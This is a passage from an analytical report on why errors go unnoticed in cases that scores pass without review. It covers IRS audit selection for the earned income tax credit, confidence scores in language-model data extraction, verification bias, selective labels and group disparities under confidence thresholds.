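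*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS's models have historically predicted whether a taxpayer misreported. It also reports that the distribution of IRS audits did not match the distribution of underpayment found in random audits. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a collaboration with the IRS, the models that performed better selected more people with high incomes for audit.

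This choice therefore affects which income groups face audits, but it doesn't seem to cause the racial gap among EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues compared models that predicted the amount of credit overclaimed with models that predicted whether the overclaim exceeded a set sum. They found that the gap arose because both kinds of model counted only credits, not because of the difference between them.

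### Objections to the tax study

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that there was "substantial uncertainty" in any estimate of audit rates by race. The two-sided estimate partly addresses this. The researchers also got similar results when they used neighbourhoods alone, and when they left out the 27% of taxpayers with a missing name or location. Voter records from six other states supported the method. By September the IRS (2023) had validated the study's general findings in its own research.

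Even thorough random audits miss some underpayment. To allow for this, the IRS raises its estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). If examiners missed more underpayment among taxpayers of one race, the comparison between races would be inaccurate. Elzayn and colleagues argue that the known problems are concentrated among people with the highest incomes, few of whom claim the EITC. The IRS is also piloting AI to help choose the sample for these audits. For the results to remain a fair check on other models, the IRS will need to know each return's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

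Some may also dispute that total underpayment is the right target. An estimated quarter of EITC payments are improper, and federal law requires agencies to measure such payments. The credit's high audit rate dates to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted tougher enforcement so that House Republicans would preserve the credit's funding. Elzayn and colleagues reply that Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other underpayment. The random audits can show who bears the burden of that priority and how much tax it leaves uncollected, but whether it is worth having is a political question.

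The cost of audits is a harder problem. The IRS spent about $370 to audit an EITC return with substantial business income and about $23 to audit any other EITC return. Ranking by predicted total underpayment would raise the expensive returns' share of audits from 3% to 93%, and so raise the average cost of an audit from $33 to about $345. Each selected return would also contain about $4,200 more underpaid tax on average. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the extra tax would far exceed the extra cost, which is right if the IRS has the money to spend.

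On a fixed budget, however, the IRS could afford only about a tenth as many audits when ranking by predicted underpayment. Based on the study's averages, each dollar spent would find about $29 of underpaid tax, compared with about $150 in overclaimed credits under the other ranking. The true difference is probably smaller, because a shorter list would contain only the largest predicted underpayments. Elzayn and colleagues accept that the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants at first. They also tested a cheaper option that changes the target but keeps the share of business returns the same. It selected more Black taxpayers than the unrestricted version, but fewer than the IRS did.

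### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023 the IRS announced that it would substantially reduce postal audits focused on the EITC and three other credits. It had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live and was piloting two new ways to select EITC returns. In 2024, GAO found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively reviewed the rules and filters in the Dependent Database, according to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* reports that the IRS agreed with all of GAO's recommendations.

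Auditing fewer people does not by itself correct the score. If the IRS halved EITC audits but selected them in the same way, the audit rate would fall from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for other claimants. The gap in percentage points would halve, but Black claimants would still be nearly three times as likely to be audited.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, reviewed the changes in May 2025. Its report, *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), concludes that the IRS still needed to define its process for reducing the disparity. The IRS had tested two new selection models and moved staff to other audits, but TIGTA notes that results were not yet available. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of audit selection every year.

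Since then the IRS has lost many of the people it would need for more complicated audits. Its workforce shrank by 25% (TIGTA, *Semiannual Report to Congress*, 2025), and its audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 (CBS News, *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*). Congress may also see a stronger case for cheap audits of tax credits, because the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025, or about $28.1 billion (Cohn, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, 2026). These figures don't show that the cut in audits caused the increase.

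*IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that in September 2026 audits still fell mainly on the richest and the poorest taxpayers. To find out whether the racial gap has narrowed, the IRS would have to repeat the estimate on returns it selected after the 2023 changes.

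## Language models that extract data from documents

The care-programme and tax-audit scores ranked whole cases, but software that extracts data from documents can score each item separately. A clerk may therefore check one figure on an invoice without looking at the rest of the page.

Companies use language models to copy data from invoices, insurance claims and medical records into databases. The model receives a page and a list of fields, such as the supplier, the date and the total, and returns a value for each field. Values with high confidence scores go straight into the database, a practice banks call straight-through processing, and clerks see only the rest.

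### Field-by-field review

Box, a company that stores business files, describes a typical workflow in the documentation for its extraction tool. The tool can return a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each value it extracts. Box suggests accepting values that score 0.90 or more, verifying those from 0.70 to 0.89, and reviewing anything lower. In its example, a document's title scores 0.875 and its type scores 0.5, so a person would check both. Customers must build the review queue themselves.

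Box says these thresholds should depend on how much an error matters, as the cost rule also implies. A score of 0.70 might be enough for tagging files in a library but not for extracting financial data from an invoice. Box warns that even a very high score doesn't guarantee a correct value, and tells customers to validate critical data whatever the score.

A low error rate per field can still affect many documents. If each of an invoice's 20 fields has a 98% chance of being right, and errors are independent, about 33% of invoices will contain at least one error (1 − 0.98²⁰). In practice, errors probably cluster on bad scans and unfamiliar layouts, so the share would be lower.

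### Where the score comes from

Some confidence scores come from token probabilities. A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. This average measures how predictable the text was to the model, not whether it matches the document. If a smudged 3 looks exactly like an 8, the model may write "8" with a probability of 0.99. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) attributes the poor performance of token probabilities on invoices to this problem.

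Averaging token probabilities can also hide a single uncertain token. Suppose a model writes an amount in eight tokens, seven with a probability of 0.99 and one, a blurred digit, with a probability of 0.5. The usual average (the geometric mean) is 0.91, which is above Box's threshold. The product of the eight probabilities, 0.47, is a better guide to whether the whole amount is right.

A simpler method is to ask the model for a confidence score. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompt the model to give a score from 0 to 100 with each value. But the model generates this score as text, like the rest of its output, and nothing makes it match the observed rate of correct answers. Models also tend to give high scores whether or not the value is right.

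Software can also run the same query several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers match. This exposes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but not consistent ones, such as always mistaking the date of printing for the invoice date. Five attempts also yield only a handful of different scores, too few to rank thousands of fields precisely.

In the last method, a model checks the extracted values. With one prompt in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (2026), the checking model argues why each value might be wrong and then scores it from 0 to 100. The score reflects whether the checker finds a fault, so a wrong value can score high if both models misread the page in the same way or if the value looks plausible.

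Kumar and, separately, Jin and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well three of these methods rank errors. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random order. Kumar tested GPT-4o, and Jin and colleagues tested two newer models, which is why the table shows ranges.

| Documents | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices (Kumar's test) | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
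| Real invoices (Jin's test) | – | 0.70–0.74 | 0.66–0.73 |
| Synthetic invoices | – | 0.60–0.61 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Advertising orders | – | 0.55–0.60 | 0.56–0.63 |

All of them beat random order, some only slightly. But token probabilities contain more information than their average does. Kumar trained a classifier on the average, the lowest probabilities and the spread, taken from two differently worded readings of each page, and AUROC rose to 0.88.

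### How a lost minus sign gets through

Accountants often write negative amounts in parentheses. In an invented bank statement that Lonkar describes, a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees appears as (480,000.00). If the model drops the parentheses and returns 480,000.00 with a confidence of 0.97, the software accepts the value because the score is above 0.90. No clerk checks it, and the payment enters the company's books as income.

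The account held 2,610,250 rupees before the payment and 2,130,250 after it. If the accounting software recalculates the balance, it gets 3,090,250, which is too high by 960,000, or twice the payment. Someone reconciling the accounts would notice the gap and could trace it to the missing sign. But a lender judging whether the customer can repay a loan might extract only the transactions. It would then have no balance to compare them with, and might never discover the error.

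A figure from the wrong column can even pass an arithmetic check. Lonkar also gives an invented management report, with amounts in thousands of rupees:

| | October | September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 18,420 | 17,980 |
| Operating expenses | (12,760) | (12,210) |
| Operating profit | 5,660 | 5,770 |

If a model reads revenue, expenses and profit from September's column instead of October's, all three values are wrong, but a check that revenue minus expenses equals profit still passes. Lonkar therefore recommends reporting such checks separately from the evidence for each value. A reviewer should see the image of the figure, the exact characters, the column it came from and the result of any check.

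Real models make similar mistakes with high stated confidence. In Jin and colleagues' tests, one model mistook a document's print time for its issue date (confidence 0.943) and confused a document's sender with its recipient (confidence 0.953). Under Box's suggested thresholds, no person would have checked either value.

*FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests how often models misread such details on 859 financial pages, in which experts marked 9,481 facts. Copying "(1,200)" as "1,200" counts as an error because it reverses the meaning. The 13 systems tested got between 65.7% and 97.2% of the facts right. Ordinary measures of text accuracy can hide these errors. One system scored 95.7% on word overlap but got only 54.1% of currency symbols and units right.

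A clerk can spot a blank field more easily than a plausible wrong value. GPT-5 got 81.7% of the facts right and left out 13.4%, so about 5% were present but wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best system, the same calculation gives about 1%. He et al. deliberately chose visually complex pages, so routine invoices should be easier. They didn't record confidence, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how many wrong values would score high enough to skip review.

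### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration, which converts each score into the accuracy observed at that score, would not have caught the lost minus sign if most other values with the same score were right. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, a paper from October, explain why by splitting the average squared error of a score into three parts:

error = N + I + M

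N is unavoidable noise. I is the error caused by information that the score leaves out. M is the mismatch between each score and the real accuracy at that score, the only part recalibration can remove.

In their example, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% are right. The other 20% all confuse minutes with hours. The average squared error is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9², which is 0.17. Changing every score to 0.8 makes the scores perfectly calibrated but lowers the average squared error only to 0.16. All of the remaining error is I, because anyone who knew which questions involved converting time could predict every mistake.

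Recalibration can also disrupt review. In one of the paper's tests, a small Qwen model answered mathematics problems. The test treated accepting a wrong answer as ten times as bad as reviewing an answer, so the rule was to accept any answer that scored at least 0.9. When the researchers fitted the score correction to easier problems, the highest score was 0.900015, and the rule accepted 73.0% of answers. Refitting it to harder problems lowered the highest score to 0.899516, and the rule accepted none.

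For this to happen, 73% of the answers must have scored between 0.9 and 0.900015. Corrections that preserve the order of scores often merge many scores into one value, so a tiny shift can move most cases across the threshold together. If the scores are accurate, the expected cost hardly changes, because accepting an answer with a 0.9 chance of being right costs the same on average as reviewing it. But the reviewers' workload rises from 27% of answers to all of them, so a company with only enough clerks to review 27% would quickly fall behind.

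Dey and colleagues also tested whether recalibrating the scores before setting a threshold helps. In 23 of 24 comparisons, they got slightly lower costs by using the same checked answers to set a threshold directly on the original scores.

### Opposite errors that cancel out

Dey and colleagues simulated two equally large groups of answers, one with confidence scores that were too low and the other with scores that were too high. Among answers scoring 0.65, the first group was right 75% of the time and the second 55%. Their combined accuracy was exactly 65%, so comparing accuracy with scores without separating the groups would not reveal the errors.

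The researchers compared the score-only check with one that also used each answer's group. With 500 checked answers, the group-based check detected the problem in 97% of simulations. The score-only check raised an alarm in about 5%, its normal rate of false alarms. With only 100 checked answers, the group-based check detected the problem in 36% of simulations, so a sample that small could easily miss a gap this large.

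The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose a company accepts 10,000 printed and 10,000 handwritten values, all with a score of 0.95. If 99% of the printed values and 91% of the handwritten ones are right, the average accuracy is 95%, which matches the score. But the handwritten values contain 900 of the 1,000 errors. Auditors would find this only if they recorded which values were handwritten.

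The simulation assumes that the auditor already knows which groups to compare. In another part of the study, software searched for a group without that information and found 510 answers from a Qwen model that had an average confidence of 0.92, though only 1.2% were right. The researchers inspected 20 of the model's long answers, and all 20 had hit a 1,024-token limit before finishing. The model had given each token a high probability, so the confidence stayed high even though the final answer was missing.

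A company can catch this fault by rejecting any output of exactly the maximum length. Extraction systems also need a check for incomplete output. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o and GPT-5 often stopped partway through a financial page, and raising the length limit did not solve the problem.

Adding new information to the score can help more than recalibrating it. When a Qwen model judged each of its own mathematics answers in a second pass, the average squared error of its recalibrated verdicts was 0.155, compared with 0.196 for the best correction of the original score. The second pass took 0.04 seconds per answer, while writing the answer took 11 seconds. But these were mathematics problems, and a model that checks its answer against a misleading document may repeat its first mistake.

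### Errors above the threshold

In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) had two clinicians rate the accuracy of values extracted from insurance claims, such as injury severity and lawsuit risk. Accuracy was at least 4 out of 5 in every category, and the researchers describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, though the clinicians agreed with each other only moderately. The claims were synthetic. A language model wrote each claim's notes, letters and phone transcripts from a shared summary, which kept the facts consistent, whereas real claims contain bad scans and contradictions. The researchers also warn that their safeguards can't fully prevent coherent but incorrect values.

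The results were much worse on legal questions. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) put 60 Indian contract-law cases to three chatbots and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and Meta AI in 31.7%. These are shares of all 60 cases, so the error rate among high-confidence verdicts alone would be the same or higher. The prompt told the chatbots to act as senior judges and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated their confidence. The task was also legal reasoning, not copying facts from a document.

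Task difficulty may explain part of the contrast. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on reasoning tasks and found that they were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. In the legal test, accuracy fell to between 50% and 70% on ten cases about recent changes in the law. If extraction follows the same pattern, a confidence threshold set using clean invoices will let through too many errors on difficult ones.

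Error rates also vary with the type of information extracted. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) examined 249,252 instances of contract clauses and found that the rate of invented content differed by about 40 percentage points between claims about time and claims about obligations or numbers. This gap is not visible in the overall rate. Two models with similar overall rates also erred in opposite directions. These results do not include confidence scores, but they are another reason to set thresholds separately for each type of field.

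### How well scores direct review

Reviewing the lowest scores first is worthwhile if clerks find more errors that way than by checking at random. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a study by employees of the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, tests this directly on the treatment histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, a model decided whether a new line of therapy (a new stage of treatment) had begun. It disagreed with clinicians on 56 of 780 changes.

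The team then simulated review using decisions clinicians had already made. The goal was to leave no more than 5% of patients with an uncorrected error.

| How patients are chosen for review | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Least support from clinicians' earlier decisions first | 44.6% |
| Only patients with errors (impossible in practice) | 29.8% |

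Using stated confidence to choose which patients to review saved about a quarter of the work compared with random review, even though 96% of the scores were 8 or higher out of 10. Much of that saving came from the length of the treatment history, because the team multiplied together the scores for each patient's treatment changes, which gave patients with more changes lower combined scores. These combined scores overestimated the remaining errors, so a clinic relying on them to decide when to stop would have checked 84% of patients, continuing well after it had reached the goal.

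Oni and colleagues got a better ranking by replacing the stated number with a record of clinicians' corrections. They grouped similar treatment changes and estimated the chance that a decision was wrong as

(e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of similar decisions that clinicians have checked, e is how many they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such changes. If π is 0.2 and clinicians overturned 4 of 12 decisions, the estimate is 4.8 / 16, or 0.30. This works because the errors clustered by type of change. The model was wrong on 0.6% of switches to a different class of drug but 28% of changes involving a transplant.

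Evidence from the document itself can also improve the ranking. Jin and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC combined image sharpness, the value's position on similar documents, arithmetic checks and agreement with a second model into one score, which had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.997. With a target of at most 10% errors among accepted values, they could accept 49% to 72% of fields without review. Using stated confidence alone, they could accept no more than 7%, because even the values with the highest confidence included too many errors.

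A 10% error target is too loose for most payments. Out of 1,000 fields from real invoices, the system would accept 494, and up to 49 of those could be wrong. With a 5% target it would accept only 281. The researchers' guarantee of the error limit assumes that new documents resemble those used to set the threshold. They expect unfamiliar layouts to get low scores and go to a clerk.

Kumar's paper reports 99.1% accuracy when software accepts the highest-scoring 80% of fields, which can't be correct because 26.6% of the test fields were wrong. Even if the rejected 20% were all errors, the accepted fields would still include errors amounting to 6.6% of all the test fields, which limits accuracy to about 92%. The abstract attributes the 99.1% to the "top confidence band", which may be a smaller group. The test also had only 267 fields. The AUROC of 0.93 for a combined score still supports the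 view that such scores are good at ranking correct fields above wrong ones.

### Missing results from live systems

All of these results come from benchmarks, synthetic documents or stored records. No published figures have surfaced on how many errors a live system accepted because their scores were above the review threshold. Live results could be better, because companies often receive documents in the same few layouts from regular suppliers. They could also be worse, because clerks miss errors and documents change. Many of the tests used small or older models. Newer models may misread fewer values, but that wouldn't show that their confidence scores are any better at separating the remaining errors from correct values.

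Some companies may already have the data. Jin and colleagues say that financial institutions must check samples of processed items, including those accepted automatically, but they don't report the results. Others may be unable to reconstruct the data. Box advises customers to track how often high-scoring values are right, but its tool doesn't save the scores. Unless a customer stores them when the values arrive, it can't later find out whether the value behind a wrong payment scored 0.91 or 0.99.

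## Why the errors go unnoticed: the cases compared

Law firms, banks, hospitals, tax authorities and data-extraction companies learn the truth mainly about the cases they choose to examine. They can easily assume, wrongly, that what they learn from those cases is true of all their cases.

### Truth recorded only where someone looked

Measuring accuracy only on the cases chosen for checking can make a test look far better than it is. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate this verification bias with an invented programme that scans 500 people. The scan looks abnormal for 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. The other 400 have normal scans, but 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, which finds the disease in five.

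Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of the 55 with the disease, or 91%. The five it missed were among 40 people with normal scans, who represent 400, so the scan probably missed about 50 people in total. Scaling up the abnormal group similarly gives about 67 people with the disease. The scan's sensitivity is therefore 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It becomes unreliable when the checks find only a few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two people with the disease instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with one it would be 87%. A difference of a few cases can easily be chance. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because its follow-up examinations found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered the figure to 70%.

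The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors picked the 40 people because of worrying symptoms, those people were probably sicker than the other 360, and the correction would exaggerate how many cases the scan missed.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 in which 26% had the bias and their authors hadn't recognised it.

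Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a closely related problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. If judges detain people who seem unreliable in ways that the files don't record, the released defendants are more likely to return than detained ones with identical files, and a model trained on the released group will underestimate the risk of releasing the others. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), such unrecorded information makes it harder to judge whether a model would do better than people. Without further assumptions, the data may only narrow the answer to a range.

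*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that selective labels are common well beyond criminal justice. Money-laundering alerts are an example.

### How a dashboard stays steady while recall falls

Suppose 500 of an institution's cases are truly positive. The score sends 400 of them to reviewers, who find 360. A second team rechecks the reviewed cases and correctly reports that the reviewers found 90% of the positives in those cases. Then conditions change, perhaps because fraudsters adopt a new method, and the score sends only 300 of the 500 to reviewers.

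| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 500 | 500 |
| Sent to reviewers | 400 | 300 |
| Found by reviewers | 360 | 270 |
| Result of checks on reviewed cases | 90% | 90% |
| True recall | 72% | 54% |
| Missed without any review | 100 | 200 |

The checks still show 90% because they measure the reviewers, who are as good as before. A manager would see that reviewers found 90 fewer cases, but might conclude that there was less fraud to find. Even that drop would not appear if the number of fraud cases had risen to 667 in the meantime. Reviewers would then have received 400 of them and found 360, the same numbers as before, although recall would still have fallen to 54%.

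The yields that banks track have the same weakness. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that if the test result alone determines who gets checked, the estimated share of positive results that are correct is unbiased, even though the estimate of sensitivity isn't. A bank's yield can therefore be accurate without showing how much the bank misses.

When staff capacity sets the threshold, as it did at U.S. Bank, the figures on the dashboard can even improve while recall falls. Suppose a team reviews the 500 highest-scoring of 10,000 cases each month and finds 150 of the 300 true positives. If the number of cases doubles and the mix stays the same, the top 500 will have higher scores and might contain 200 true positives. Yield rises from 30% to 40%, but recall falls from 50% to 33% because there are now 600 true positives to find. The threshold rises without anyone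 deciding to raise it, because the team can still review only 500 cases.

### Retraining, expiry and late outcomes

Retraining a model on review results can make it repeat past misses. Suppose 1,000 similar cases include 200 true positives, but the model gives most of them low scores. Staff review 100 of the cases, which contain 20 true positives, and recognise only ten. The recorded share of positives among reviewed cases is then 10%, when the real share is 20%. If the institution also records every unreviewed case as negative, the share in the training data falls to 1%. The next model will probably score these cases even lower, so staff will review fewer of them and be less likely to discover the mistake.

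*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on observed outcomes has to extrapolate to all other cases and may get them wrong. No published study seems to have measured how many misses this loop adds in a working review system.

Reviewers' mistakes do the most damage to a model when they are all in the same direction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found this pattern among 259 clinicians who chose treatments for severe breathing problems in scenarios based on real hospital cases. On the decisions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians working alone were right 62% of the time. Seeing the AI's wrong predictions lowered this to 50%. Replacing those predictions with a message that the model "defers to you" restored some of the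 accuracy, but clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they had without any AI, even though they had all confirmed that the message didn't mean the patient was healthy. A model trained on their decisions could learn to underestimate illness.

Some cases expire before anyone examines them. At Merrill, old alerts expired this way, so they did not form a backlog that grew every month and would eventually have raised questions.

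Other outcomes, such as interval cancers, may arrive too late to be much use. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty* that in lending and criminal justice there is nothing to check at the time of the decision, because the default or new offence hasn't happened and may never happen. If a lender refuses an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid.

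People harmed by a missing review seldom know enough to complain. A plaintiff can't ask about a memo it has never heard of, and a patient doesn't know that someone healthier got a place in a care programme. A woman with an interval cancer knows her diagnosis but probably not the score her last scan received. People the software wrongly flags are more likely to notice, for example when the IRS withholds their refund. An institution that relies on complaints will therefore hear more about unnecessary reviews than about missing ones.

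### Why confident errors cluster in particular groups

A model is often confidently wrong about one group because it has learned a shortcut that works for most other cases. Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect fluid on X-rays may learn to detect the tube instead. It can then classify a patient with fluid but no tube as healthy with high confidence, and that patient may be one whom nobody has diagnosed or treated.

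Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays. They let models answer only when confidence passed a threshold, then raised the threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. But accuracy for the group where the model started out least accurate fell on a dataset of celebrity photos, went both up and down on three datasets, including the X-rays, and rose slowly on the fifth.

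The fifth dataset tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. When the model gave only the more confident half of its answers, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Because errors fell more in the second group, the worst group's error rate went from 1.5 times the other's to five times.

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin, which equals its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Confidence here is on a scale that starts at zero and has no upper limit. With a threshold of t,

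accuracy = P(margin ≥ t) / [P(margin ≥ t) + P(margin ≤ −t)]

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the average margin is 1, raising the threshold t from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 84% to 96%. If the average is −0.5, the same change lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because most of the confident answers are wrong. The researchers prove that for many symmetrical curves, a higher threshold improves a group's accuracy if the model is right at least half the time for that group, and lowers it otherwise.

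They chose datasets on which models were known to use shortcuts, so their results don't show how common the problem is. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three newer image models, each set to answer roughly 80% of the time. In five of six tests on photos of birds against land or water, the worst group had a higher error rate than it would have had if the model had abstained without regard to group. In one of those five, the rates were 28.1% and 22.7%. They found no clear excess on a second dataset, which showed 60 kinds of object in six kinds of setting.

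Language can also divide cases into groups. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models in 14 languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average and confidence by only 1.8. A confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English gave 90% in Tamil. Out of 1,000 requests in each language, the software would accept about 850 in English, with 43 errors, and 800 in Tamil, with 80 errors. A company that tested only in English would miss this difference. Testing on machine-translated examples might miss it too, since those were easier for the models than human translations.

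Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, found that the main problem can be too much review rather than too little. They gave three commercial models digital-assistant requests in 51 languages and accepted answers using a confidence threshold of 0.9. Accepted answers were wrong at most 8.2% of the time in any language, compared with 3.6% to 5.1% in English. But one model sent 32% of all Swahili requests to human review even though it had answered them correctly, compared with 22% in English. The same model did much worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with up to 29% of its accepted answers wrong in Urdu.

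Groups with little training data can therefore suffer whether or not a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. If it does, their cases go to human reviewers more often, which in lending can mean longer waits. If confidence stays high, the model's errors on their cases go through without review.

The cause may be that the cases are harder rather than that the group is unfamiliar. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) compared English with 16 African languages on the same exam questions. Confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better in English (AUROC 0.82) than in the African languages (0.60). But the gap almost disappeared when Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was equal. Whatever the cause, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions in African languages by itself if errors were to stay at the English level,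 leaving people to check the rest.

It is also hard to guess which group will be affected. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, the researchers expected one model's confidence to be especially unreliable on Indian English. But its calibration error there was 0.063, well below its median of 0.157 on seven comparable tasks.

The medical evidence is thinner. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of mammography studies, describes one study in which six of the seven cancers with low scores were in women with dense breasts, but seven cancers are too few to establish a pattern. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) examined rare findings on chest X-rays and found that taking subgroups into account when setting thresholds reduced the number missed, but many were still missed.

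### The cases side by side

| Case | What the score predicts | What low-scoring cases get | How rare the errors are | Does the truth surface? | Who gains from not looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Relevance, as reviewers judge it | No review | Roughly 9 per 1,000 unread documents in the Redgrave experiment | Rarely, unless a copy turns up elsewhere | The side handing over documents |
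| Money laundering | How suspicious activity looks | No investigation | Common just below the threshold, unknown further down | Rarely | The bank, which needs fewer investigators |
| Screening in Sweden | Cancer | One reader instead of two | About 1 interval cancer per 1,000 women, judging by Norwegian data | Usually, within a few years | The programme, which needs fewer readings |
| Screening in Germany | Cancer | Two readers, who read faster | Probably just under 1 per 1,000, judging by Norwegian data | Usually, within a few years | The programme and the software's maker |
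| Care programme | Medical costs | A doctor's review, or none | Common | Yes, in health records, if someone compares them | Nobody obvious |
| Tax audits | Wrongly claimed credits | No ordinary audit | Common | Only through random audits | People who hide business income |
| Data extraction | Whether a value is correct | No review | Unknown in live systems | Sometimes, when accounts don't balance | The company, which needs fewer clerks |

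A quick check is unlikely to reveal rare errors. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, the lower-scoring half of the scans contained seven cancers, or 1.4 per 1,000. A radiologist who looked through 100 of those scans would have had an 87% chance of encountering no cancer. Yet a panel judged that six of the seven were clearly visible.

Errors were common in the bank, hospital and tax cases, so rarity can't fully explain why they went unnoticed. At the banks and the hospital, the information needed to find them was already available in test results or health records. The IRS had suitable random audits but no data on race.

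Incentives explain some of the neglect. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) observes that lawyers searching their own client's files for documents to give an opponent may have limited reason to search as well as they can. Banks pay for every extra investigation, while the benefits of catching a money launderer go mostly to other people. But the hospital had no such motive, since giving places to healthier patients probably made its programme less effective. The usual accuracy check gave it no reason to look further.

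### Errors nobody had measured and errors left in place

In some of these cases, the institution didn't know about the errors. The hospital apparently hadn't compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores before Obermeyer's team did. Companies that extract data may know how often their clerks correct a value but not how often an accepted value is wrong.

An institution can also run a test and still miss its errors, as happened with the elusion test in the Redgrave experiment. Grossman and Cormack compare some reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. They write that if the people reading a sample know or can guess how colleagues marked the documents, there is no limit to how wrong the resulting estimate may be.

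U.S. Bank and Merrill did know about the problem from their own samples, but for years neither fixed it. More sampling would have made little difference at either firm unless someone with a budget had been required to act on the results.

An institution can reasonably leave a known error in place when it has weighed the harm openly, as the Swedish screening team did when it set a limit on extra interval cancers before its trial. U.S. Bank, by contrast, hid its alert limits from its regulator.

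Two enforcement cases can't show how often banks ignore their own tests, because the public record of these failures also has a selective-labels problem. A bank that found a problem and promptly lowered its threshold would probably never appear in a regulator's order, and neither would one that ignored its results without being caught.

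## Audit methods that find errors among unreviewed cases

Lawyers, banks and screening programmes have different names for their checks on unreviewed cases, but all of these checks estimate the false omission rate. An elusion test gives the share of discarded documents that are relevant, a below-the-line test gives the share of uninvestigated alerts that deserved a report, and a cancer registry gives the share of cleared women who had cancer.

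| Cases the score passed as negative | What counted as an error | Errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents the software never served in the Redgrave experiment | An expert judged it relevant | 2 of about 235 sampled | 0.9% |
| Alerts just outside U.S. Bank's limits, up to 2009 | It led to a report | 17 of 47 sampled | 36% |
| Lowest-scoring 36% of mammograms in San Francisco | Cancer within 12 months | 49 of 41,127 | 0.12% |
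| Mammograms labelled normal in Germany | Cancer that a radiologist found | 45 of 262,055 | 0.017% |

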